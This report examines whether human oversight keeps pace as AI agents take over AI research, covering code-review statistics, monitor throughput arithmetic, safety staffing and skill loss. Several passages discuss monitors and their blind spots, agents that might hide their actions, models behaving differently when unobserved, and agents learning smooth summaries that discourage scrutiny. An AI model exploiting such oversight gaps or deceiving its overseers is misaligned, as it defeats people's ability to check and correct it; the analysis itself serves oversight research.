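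CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* summarises a study of Claude Code users. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% as they gain experience, but experienced users also interrupt it more often. Watching an agent and stopping it when it goes wrong may be a better use of attention than approving every command, provided the person really is watching. On the most complex work, the agent's requests for clarification outnumber people's interruptions by more than two to one, so this way of working also relies on the agent to request help when it needs it.

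In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) also expects oversight to weaken because people tend to stop double-checking after the first few rounds of output turn out fine. Researchers have documented this with other kinds of automation, and Lermen thinks it will be worse with AI research because the work is hard to spot-check.

### Review in open-source AI projects

Labs keep most of their code private, so the best data on review in AI development comes from projects that publish theirs. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub itself is under strain. According to Anthropic, it received about a billion commits, or saved changes, in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

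The study compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Between the two periods, the median regular contributor's submissions rose from about 6,000 lines of code a quarter to nearly 18,000. For each merged change, Bodkin and colleagues recorded whether a person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They also counted the comments people attached to particular lines.

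To find changes that AI had helped write, they looked for traces left by coding tools. Some tools add a line such as "Generated with Claude Code" to the record of a change. Others submit changes from their own accounts, or create branches (separate working copies of the code) whose names start with the tool's name. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of changes had such a trace.

The branch names are the least reliable of these clues, but leaving out the doubtful ones lowers the total by only about 0.1 percentage points. AI use that leaves no trace is a much bigger problem, because code copied from a chatbot, or written with a tool that adds no marker, looks the same as code typed by hand. The changes with no detected AI use must therefore include a good deal of AI-written code, which makes it hard to compare them with the changes where AI use was detected.

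Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts in a separate group because each had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. They call these accounts fleet operators.

| Type of change | Share with human review, early 2024 | Share with human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
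| Detected AI use | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

The review rate for changes with no detected AI use has stayed close to 80%. The rate for changes with detected AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. But weighting repositories by their number of regular contributors, instead of their number of changes, eliminates the gap. A few busy repositories may therefore explain it, rather than a general tendency to accept AI-written code without review.

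The high-volume accounts look much worse, but the figures may overstate the problem. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone and did not check what their changes contained, so some of the changes may be routine updates that nobody needs to read. In repositories that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed about 40% of these accounts' changes, so part of the fall comes from new repositories joining the sample.

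Still, these accounts' share of merged changes rose from about 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026. For all three groups combined, the share of merged changes with any human review fell from 76% to 68%. The number with no human review rose from about 4,000 a month to about 16,000 in June 2026, though the number of active repositories in the sample also more than doubled.

### What the comments can tell us

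The number of comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, even for changes with no detected AI use. Most of the fall comes from changes getting bigger, so it doesn't show that reviewers have become half as careful. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the average reviewed change with no detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while its number of comments fell from 1.4 to 1.1.

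With the high-volume accounts excluded, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in total per month in June 2026 as in early 2024. The changes they reviewed contained nearly five times as many lines of code.

Comments are also a rough measure of attention. A reviewer who reads a change closely and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, and people had commented on particular lines in at most about a quarter of ordinary changes. The comment count also leaves out the summaries that reviewers write at the end of a review. Automated reviewers may now catch small mistakes that a person would once have pointed out. The line counts include generated files and copied libraries, which few people would read line by line.

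Bodkin and colleagues therefore call the decline only "suggestive of reduced attention". They have some reason to worry, since they cite a 2014 finding by McIntosh and colleagues that participation in code review predicts how many defects turn up after release. But open-source projects differ from labs in several ways; for example, their contributors may have reasons to hide their use of AI. The data is good evidence that code can outgrow review in AI development, though weaker evidence about how closely a lab's own staff read the code for their next model.

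### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses, and found that output could double without an obvious loss of quality. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged per month. The firm paid for AI tools and did not limit their use.

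It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He and his colleagues don't attribute all of this increase to AI. By comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI use had raised output by about 50%. The rest came from company-wide trends, which could include effects of AI that reached everyone at once.

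The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not increase their output by splitting their work into smaller changes. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat. If faster output and rushed review had led to a lot of bad code, that share would probably have risen.

But the number of changes at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

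| Share of all changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after. Silent approvals, in which the reviewer accepts a change without writing anything, roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention and to have given most of the extra work a quick approval. By rough arithmetic, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

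The revert rate may have stayed flat because much of the old review was unnecessary. People were already approving about half of all changes without comment, and perhaps they knew which ones were safe. Automated reviewers may also have caught enough errors to make up for the lost human reviews. In either case, the oversight gap would have grown much less than the review figures suggest.

Another explanation is that reverts are a poor measure of quality, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. Even if the share of bad changes stays constant, tripling the number of changes triples the number that someone has to find and undo. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than changes overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or for new ones in AI-written code, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written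 change with a fix than with a new feature.

For ordinary business software, this is fairly strong evidence that people can review less without obvious harm, at least for ten months. It is harder to apply to AI research. Customers complain when a product they use breaks, but a bug in an experiment may produce a plausible wrong number that other researchers may build on before anyone checks it. A revert rate would be even less useful for catching an agent that was deliberately hiding what it had done.

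### How many people it would take to watch the agents

Code review is also limited to the code that agents propose to add. Agents run commands and start experiments too, and Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that they may hand dozens of separate tasks to other agents. One instruction can therefore set off far more activity than the person who gave it could follow.

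*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that labs now oversee the agents working inside them mainly with AI monitors, which are often built from the labs' own models.

Anthropic published figures on its monitors in September 2026. One system checks what an agent is about to do and can block or change it. In August it examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A second system checks what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of the highest-priority ones go to a person.

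A billion decisions in August is about 32 million a day, of which the first system would block nearly 700. If a person spent 15 minutes investigating each one, the work would take about 170 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour days, weekends included, which a large lab could afford.

However, those 21 people would learn nothing about the actions that the monitor let through. If the lab also had staff check a random 0.1% of all actions, at five minutes each, the checks would take about 2,700 hours a day, or more than 330 people. The table compares this with a hypothetical smaller operation, in which 30,000 agents each take 200 actions a day.

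| | Smaller operation | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 6 million | 32 million |
| Blocked actions per day, at 1 in 47,000 | 128 | 686 |
| Staff hours to investigate them | 32 | 172 |
| Actions in a random 0.1% sample | 6,000 | 32,000 |
| Staff hours to check the sample | 500 | 2,700 |

The 15-minute and five-minute figures are guesses. If they are right, reviewing the random sample takes about 16 times as long as reviewing the blocked actions, however many agents there are, and still leaves 99.9% of actions unchecked.

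Random checks are also bad at finding rare problems. If the monitor missed one harmful action in every million actions, it would miss about 1,000 a month at Anthropic's scale, and the sample would contain about one of them. Staff would spend about 83,000 hours a month reviewing the sample, and they would have to recognise that one action in five minutes, perhaps without seeing what the agent did before or after. If the monitor missed one in every 10,000 instead, the sample would contain about 100, and a much smaller sample would be enough to show that the monitor was failing.

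Staff could work more efficiently by looking where trouble is likely, but with this many actions they need an automated system to find it. Anthropic's second monitor does this by ranking the transcripts it has flagged. If the 50 that reach a person each week took an hour each to read, they would take up slightly more than one full-time job. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 2,500 full-time staff. Most of them are probably harmless, and engineers also watch their own agents, so human oversight isn't limited to these 50. But people in this process see only about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and they rely on the AI to have picked the right ones.

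The amount of text is growing too. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day. The agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. If the number of agents grew in line with the world's computing power, which has been increasing about 3.3-fold a year, the ratio would reach about a million after four years.

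This estimate probably overstates the problem, because it assumes that the agents never stop writing and that all of their output is worth reading, though nobody reads every note a human colleague makes. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the agents would still write a hundred times more than the researchers could read. People would have to work from summaries, and an AI would have to write most of them. AI control researchers, who look for ways to use AI models safely even if the models try to get around their overseers, accordingly treat trusted human review time as a scarce resource.

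## How many people work on evaluation and safety

How scarce reviewers' time is depends partly on how many reviewers the labs employ. Headcounts for individual labs are hard to find, and comparing them is even harder. Most of the public evidence is indirect: an estimate for the whole field, a count of publications, one week of data on computing power, and news reports about reorganisations at OpenAI.

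### Who counts as safety staff

The number of people working on evaluation and safety depends on which work is counted. A hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers and engineers might have 50 who evaluate models or do alignment research full time, and 100 who build safeguards for its products, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. If the other 850 spend a fifth of their time reviewing code, that adds the equivalent of 170 full-time jobs. The lab could truthfully report 50, 150 or 320 people working on oversight. If it moved the safeguards engineers into a product team, it might stop counting them even though their work hadn't changed.

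The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* estimates that the AI safety field as a whole had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of roughly 40% a year. According to the page, research on making models more capable grew faster.

The page puts safety spending at 0.0004% of world GDP and capabilities spending at 10,000 times as much or more. Together, these figures imply that the world spends at least 4% of its GDP on making AI more capable, which is far too high for 2025. At least one of the two figures must be badly wrong, and the headcounts may be just as unreliable.

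If the field has grown by about 40% a year, it has grown much more slowly than the work that needs checking. Merged code per engineer at Anthropic more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The comparison is loose, because most safety researchers don't review Anthropic's code, but a field growing at close to 40% a year could not keep up with agents' output unless each person also checked far more.

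### What the labs publish

Research output is easier to count than staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the share of each lab's publications that concerns safety, and finds that this share has fallen steadily at Anthropic. A companion page, *safety blogs*, describes the method. The author collected the titles and dates of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, the latest from 2025. The author then used a Gemini model to estimate from each title how likely the piece was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, classed each piece as safety or not, and fitted a curve for each company of the safety share over time.

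The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, but also offers a more innocent explanation, which is that Anthropic may do as much safety research as ever while other teams, such as Claude Code, have more to announce.

Anthropic's 86 posts cover about five years, or some 17 a year, so a few posts on other topics can noticeably change the share about safety. If ten of the 17 were about safety, three extra posts about coding tools would lower the share from 59% to 50%, even if nobody stopped doing safety research. Publications are also a poor guide to the number of oversight staff, because people who test models before release or investigate flagged transcripts may publish very little.

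### Safety's share of computing power

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development driven by AI used about 12%. The two categories may overlap, since AI agents can also do safety research.

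The 6% is a share of computing power, so it doesn't measure how many of Anthropic's researchers work on safety. Anthropic also warns against reading it as a measure of how much the company cares about safety. According to IT之家, the company says safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure total effort.

Some algebra shows how little the figure reveals about staff numbers. Let *x* be the fraction of researchers who work on safety, and suppose each of them uses *k* times as much computing power as a colleague who doesn't. Safety's share of computing power is then

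*s* = *kx* / (*kx* + 1 − *x*).

If *s* is 6%, the fraction of researchers who work on safety depends heavily on *k*.

| Computing power per safety researcher, compared with other researchers | Fraction of researchers working on safety |
|---|---|
| The same | 6% |
| Half | 11% |
| A quarter | 20% |
| A tenth | 39% |

The same 6% could come from a lab where one researcher in seventeen works on safety or from one where nearly two in five do. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how much computing power a typical safety researcher uses, or how many safety researchers there are.

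The figure also covers only one week, and a large training run could lower safety's share of computing power for as long as it lasted. Anthropic expects its figures to change if labs agree to slow down, but the share can rise without any extra safety work. For example, if Anthropic halved the computing power for everything except safety, safety's share would rise from 6% to about 11%.

It is also hard to decide what counts as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define capabilities work for a possible cap on the computing power that companies use to improve their models. They found the boundary too fuzzy to sort every activity by its real effect, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let a company avoid the cap by relabelling its work. For example, training a model to follow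 instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and a lab that publishes its safety share would be tempted to count that training as safety.

Westover and Sheffield also ignore activities that use very little computing power. That makes sense for a cap, but it would be a serious omission in a measure of oversight, because a person can spend an hour reading an agent's transcript and use almost none.

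Outside confirmation of how Anthropic divides its computing power would have helped. METR planned to examine this in its autumn assessment, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

More is known about how OpenAI organises its safety staff than about how many it has. In July 2026 the company put its safety and research teams under a single leader, according to a Wired report summarised in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024 and whose work included tests for dangerous capabilities, was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head.

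In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. The company described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing, and nobody appears to have lost their job.

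OpenAI disputed the report on August 18. A spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the Preparedness team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, by then described as head of safety. As Constantin points out, nobody disputes that a separate leader is now responsible for each subject. The disagreement is over whether the team still exists.

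Constantin argues that spreading evaluation specialists across teams has a real drawback, because no single team now sees all the results and some dangers only show up when the results are combined. A model that has become somewhat better at both hacking and AI research may be more dangerous than either result suggests on its own. On OpenAI's account, Jain would presumably have to combine the results while also running the rest of safety. However, specialists who work alongside other researchers may hear about problems sooner, and the total hours available for evaluation may not have changed.

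There is no evidence that automation caused either reorganisation. OpenAI gave streamlining as its reason for the second, and its spokesperson did not suggest that AI had taken over any of the team's work. The timing also gives little support for a link. Stan notes that July was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader, and agents were doing far less of the company's research the first time.

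### The shortage of outside evaluators

If labs have too few overseers, outside organisations could in principle make up some of the difference, but they are short of people too. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Barnes would like METR to be many times larger and said it could raise the money, but it could not find enough qualified people, even though it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

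METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, which suggests it is trying to recruit many of the same people. An evaluator who moves from a lab to METR gains independence, but the move doesn't increase the total number of evaluators.

Placing evaluators inside labs quickly takes up much of the available staff. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) mentions an arrangement, announced in October, for six METR staff to work inside a lab. That is about a sixth of METR's August headcount of 35. The same arrangement at three more labs would bring the total to 24.

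Legislators want more outside auditing. Under a law Illinois passed in July, auditors will check whether companies keep their own promises. A bill in Massachusetts would also require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills for such a demanding scheme, and that training them may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, calls the AI world "a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, thinks a concerted effort can overcome the difficulty.

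A rough estimate supports Purser. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and dealt mainly with one question. If Massachusetts required three evaluations a year at each of four labs, and each evaluation covered four kinds of risk in the same depth, that would come to 48 assessments a year, enough work for about 29 people. That is most of METR's current staff, and the estimate leaves out the annual compliance audits that the bill also requires. But 29 is tiny compared with the staff of the labs, so the difficulty is more in finding people who can do the work than in needing a huge workforce.

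At METR's top salary, those 29 people would cost nearly $15 million a year. That is more than the $10 million annual budget of the US government's centre for testing AI models, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has lost staff, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

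Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until enough independent auditors exist, Irwin reports. The centre could hardly do much of that work at its present size.

### Would automation mean fewer overseers?

AI could ease this shortage or make it worse. If AI can do what overseers do, it will substitute for them, and labs will hire fewer. If it produces more work that only people can judge, or tools that only skilled people can use well, it will complement overseers by making each one more valuable, and labs will want more of them.

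Labour economics has a standard result for weighing these effects. Suppose a lab gets its oversight from a combination of people and AI tools. If the tools become 1% cheaper while pay stays the same, the number of overseers the lab wants to employ changes by about

*c*(η − σ)%.

Here *c* is the tools' share of the cost of oversight, and σ is how easily AI can replace people, as in Kwa's model of coding. The term η is the percentage by which the lab increases its oversight when oversight becomes 1% cheaper. The lab hires more people only if η is larger than σ.

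Suppose AI tools account for half the cost, the tools become 10% cheaper, and η is 0.5. If AI replaces people easily, with σ at 2, the lab wants about 7.5% fewer overseers. If AI and people mostly have to work together, with σ at 0.2, the lab wants about 1.5% more.

The value of η depends partly on why a lab does oversight. If a law requires one evaluation every four months, a lab that does only the minimum won't run more when tools get cheaper, so η is close to zero and the lab saves money by cutting staff. A lab that wants to know what its agents are doing might use cheaper tools to check things that nobody checked before.

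The amount of checking to be done is growing. If there is *g* times as much to check, and people still do a fraction *h* of it at their old speed, the lab needs *gh* times as many overseers. For example, if the work grows eightfold and AI takes over three quarters of it, the lab needs twice as many overseers as before. It needs fewer than before only if AI takes over more than seven eighths.

A growing staff does not prove that AI complements overseers. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of human reviewers rose even as AI took on much more of the reviewing, apparently because there were many more changes to review.

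Pay would be a better clue to whether AI makes overseers more valuable or replaces them. If it makes them more valuable, their pay should rise faster than that of capabilities researchers with similar skills, and if it replaces them, their pay should fall behind. The comparison is needed because the AI boom has pushed up pay for both groups. It would also help to know how many hours of human work go into each evaluation, and whether a team that adopts an automated reviewer keeps hiring while a similar team without one does not.

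METR's unfilled jobs are consistent with overseers becoming more valuable, but a simpler explanation is that METR has to match what labs pay for the same technical skills, whether or not automation has made evaluators more productive. Growing public concern about AI could also cause a shortage. 金融界 reports that governments, companies and even religious groups have asked METR for help. They might have done so even if no lab had automated any of its research.

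Evidence about particular tasks is more direct, and it is mixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one task where AI looks like a substitute for people. The company pays outsiders bounties for finding "jailbreaks", which are ways to trick a model or its filters into giving forbidden help. In February it set a goal of developing an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as its hundreds of participants combined, and in October it said it had met the goal. It had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic was testing its own system, but the task has a fairly clear measure of success, and AI tends to do well at such tasks. The participants are also not employees, so the result doesn't show whether Anthropic has cut or stopped hiring safety staff.

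Designing a good evaluation is harder to automate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR on abilities that matter for AI research. One task was to design new evaluations. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The labs' unreleased models may do better, and METR's staff could be demanding judges of work in their own specialty. For now, designing evaluations seems to need people, and each new generation of models creates more of this work.

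None of this settles which prediction is right. The OpenAI reorganisations don't help decide between them, since they apparently involved no job losses and had no known link to automation. Both predictions could be true in the same lab, which might need fewer people to attack its filters and more to design its evaluations while its total headcount stayed the same.

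## What staff stop understanding when AI does the work

A lab could keep all its oversight staff and still lose oversight capacity if those people came to understand less of the work they check. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a similar worry about industrial automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating a process leaves its human operators with the rare and difficult cases that the machine can't handle. Operators had learned to handle such cases by running the process every day. Automation takes that practice away, and a more reliable machine leaves them less prepared for when it fails.

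Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because approving an agent's work all day wears down the attention, judgement and skill needed to oversee it well.

An engineer who starts and restarts training runs by hand sees hundreds of routine problems and learns which ones matter. If an agent takes over the restarts, the engineer hears only about the run the agent couldn't fix. That run is probably the hardest of the month, and the engineer has seen fewer ordinary runs to compare it with.

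The argument assumes that skills fade without practice and that the hard cases still need people. If agents eventually handle the hard cases better than people do, it may not matter that engineers have forgotten how to rescue a training run. But overseers also have to judge whether to trust the agents, and a lab can't leave that judgement entirely to the agents.

### Three ways for knowledge to fade

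Chan and colleagues warn that people lose touch with work they no longer do. Mitchell and colleagues describe this happening to experienced developers who supervise coding agents. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but developers who rely on them learn little about the code and so depend on the shortcuts even more the next time.

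Experts also rely on AI too much, especially when a task is slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. This may happen a lot in labs, since Anthropic reports that its staff now do a wider range of work and do it faster. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods, and cites studies of lost expertise even in safety-critical work.

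Automation can take away the tasks beginners learn from. At Anthropic, a new employee might start by fixing an export button that doesn't work. With more experience, they might investigate why a network slows down under heavy load, and eventually decide what the team should build next. Agents are best at the first kind of task, so they tend to take over early-career work first.

Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter for The Information, wrote from a machine learning conference in July 2026 that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told her that for most tasks he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern. One researcher's preference doesn't show how many interns OpenAI has turned away. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people build elite skills, found that newer cohorts practise in a way consistent with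 heavy use of AI, but its tests could not show that AI caused the change.

A shortage of experts would take years to appear. If it takes five years to turn a beginner into a good reviewer, a lab that stopped hiring beginners in 2026 would start to run short of good reviewers in 2031. On the faster forecasts, agents will be doing most AI research well before then. In that case, it matters more whether today's senior staff keep their knowledge than whether today's beginners acquire it.

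Finally, people learn from one another, and they have fewer reasons to talk when an AI can answer their questions. One Anthropic employee says work before AI ran on a "gift economy of small favors", such as helping a colleague get a script to run. Each favour made both people slightly more aware of each other's work. Asking Claude is faster and leaves no favour to return, but the employee regards each request as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

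The fall in posts to OpenAI's technical support channel fits this pattern. As far as the company knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Attendance at office hours also fell on several teams, one of which stopped holding them.

OpenAI presents this as good news, and it may well be. Researchers presumably get answers sooner, and the support teams can work on something else. But the support teams also learned from the questions what was going wrong. Suppose a faulty update breaks 30 researchers' experiments. If they all ask for help in the same channel, the support team will soon see that their problems have a common cause. If each researcher's agent finds its own workaround, everyone gets back to work faster, but perhaps nobody learns that the update was faulty, and the code now contains 30 workarounds. The lab could search its agents' logs for such patterns,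 though somebody would have to think to look.

The number of posts doesn't show whether any of this has happened. It would help to know whether the remaining questions have become harder and how long people now take to answer them. If agents deal with all the easy questions, the support staff, like Bainbridge's operators, will have only the hard cases left and less practice at solving them.

### An experiment on learning with AI

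The most direct evidence that AI can interfere with learning comes from a randomised experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship.

Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio: writing a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and writing a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the full solution on request. All 52 then took a 14-question quiz about Trio without AI.

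The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), so an average member of the AI group would have scored below about three quarters of the other group. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, although all 26 of its members completed both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time.

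The gap was widest on questions about debugging, and people who supervise AI-written code badly need to be able to find and explain errors. The group without AI probably learned more of this skill because they made more errors (a median of three each, compared with one in the AI group) and had to fix them on their own. Some of these errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin did not plan the breakdown by question type in advance, so it deserves less weight than the overall result.

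They also watched recordings of the participants' screens and found six ways of using the assistant, with very different results.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
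| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows, who used AI to help them understand the task, averaged about 69%. The whole AI group averaged about 51%, so the group without AI must have scored around 67%. The twelve therefore learned about as much as the people who had no AI.

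However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or keener to learn. Each row also covers only a few participants. People who retyped the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it in, so spending longer on the code apparently didn't help unless they also thought about it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this experiment with others, and their main results conflict. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised later scores on tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.

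The trials are more consistent on which uses of the assistant helped and which did harm. In the trial with the positive result, the people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts. In the larger set, most of the harm was to people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to a lab. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agents, because handing over a whole task takes even less involvement than using a chat assistant. But lab staff have much more reason to learn than participants paid a flat fee and told to finish quickly, and they have months instead of an hour. The experiment also measured how well people learn something new, while Bainbridge's argument is mainly about losing skills people already have. That difference may not matter much in AI research, where the tools change so often that even senior staff are constantly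 learning new ones.

### How much understanding is enough

No one could understand everything that a lab's agents produce, so overseers need some idea of how much they have to understand. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. People above it can check an AI's output for more than whether it sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when a task has gone beyond what the system can safely do and somebody needs to step in. Lin and colleagues think that being good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. Someone below the threshold can still approve the output, but their approval gives little assurance that the work is sound.

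Staff don't need to keep every manual skill. Software engineers can forget a language's exact syntax, but they need to know how a program can fail, why it has the design it has, and which conditions must always hold. In AI research, one such condition might be that no test question appears in the training data. Lin and colleagues suggest checking engineers' understanding by planting a bug and seeing whether they can diagnose it without AI. They describe handing every bug back to the AI as a warning sign that an engineer no longer understands enough.

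Attention alone isn't enough to stay above the threshold, because a vigilant overseer might notice a problem at once and still not know what to do about it.

Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. While the AI is working well, tests pass and the work gets done, so nobody notices what staff have forgotten. They find out when something unusual happens and somebody has to work out which assumption failed. Making the AI more accurate doesn't solve this, since rarer failures give staff less practice and fewer signs that they are out of practice.

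They offer no measurements to show where the threshold lies or that the collapse is sudden. But even a small loss of knowledge could do a lot of damage. Suppose that tracing a failure to its cause takes ten steps, and that one wrong step ruins the search. An engineer who gets each step right 95% of the time will find the cause of about 60% of failures. At 90% per step, that falls to 35%, and at 80%, to 11%. This decline is steep but not sudden, and real engineers would do better because they can retry a step or ask a colleague.

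Oversight is often a team's job. One engineer may understand the data and another the training code, so that together they understand the experiment. Lin and colleagues warn that a team can lose this shared knowledge if it stops writing down the reasons for its decisions and defers to the AI. Any test of understanding, such as the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, therefore has to cover the team as well as its individual members.

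It also has to keep people from using AI, which is hard. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway. In the second, with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem only by switching to another recruitment platform and recording people's screens.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They point out that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that agents are improving faster than people can adapt, which seems plausible since lab staff were reading most of the code until recently. Their evidence that AI use damages thinking in general is less convincing here. It includes brain recordings of people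 writing essays with a chatbot, which reveal little about how well an experienced engineer can review an agent's work.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that training could make poor oversight worse. If a company trains its agents to produce work that users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write smooth summaries that discourage a closer look. The researchers present this as a possibility and have not shown that it has happened at any lab.

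### What lab staff say about their own work

Some people who work with these agents every day report that they are losing track of their own research. Daniel Selsam, who had been at OpenAI for almost five years, wrote a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. Its main concern is that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people can no longer find out how the models behave when they think nobody is watching. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Selsam also writes that researchers are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and that they increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". Selsam barely looks at raw code any more.

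Anthropic published similar remarks from its own employees. One had not written any code for about five months. Another feels unnecessary on days when everything works, but when everything breaks for unclear reasons, realises that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is very close to what Bainbridge predicted. A more optimistic colleague thinks people are still better than AI at seeing the bigger picture.

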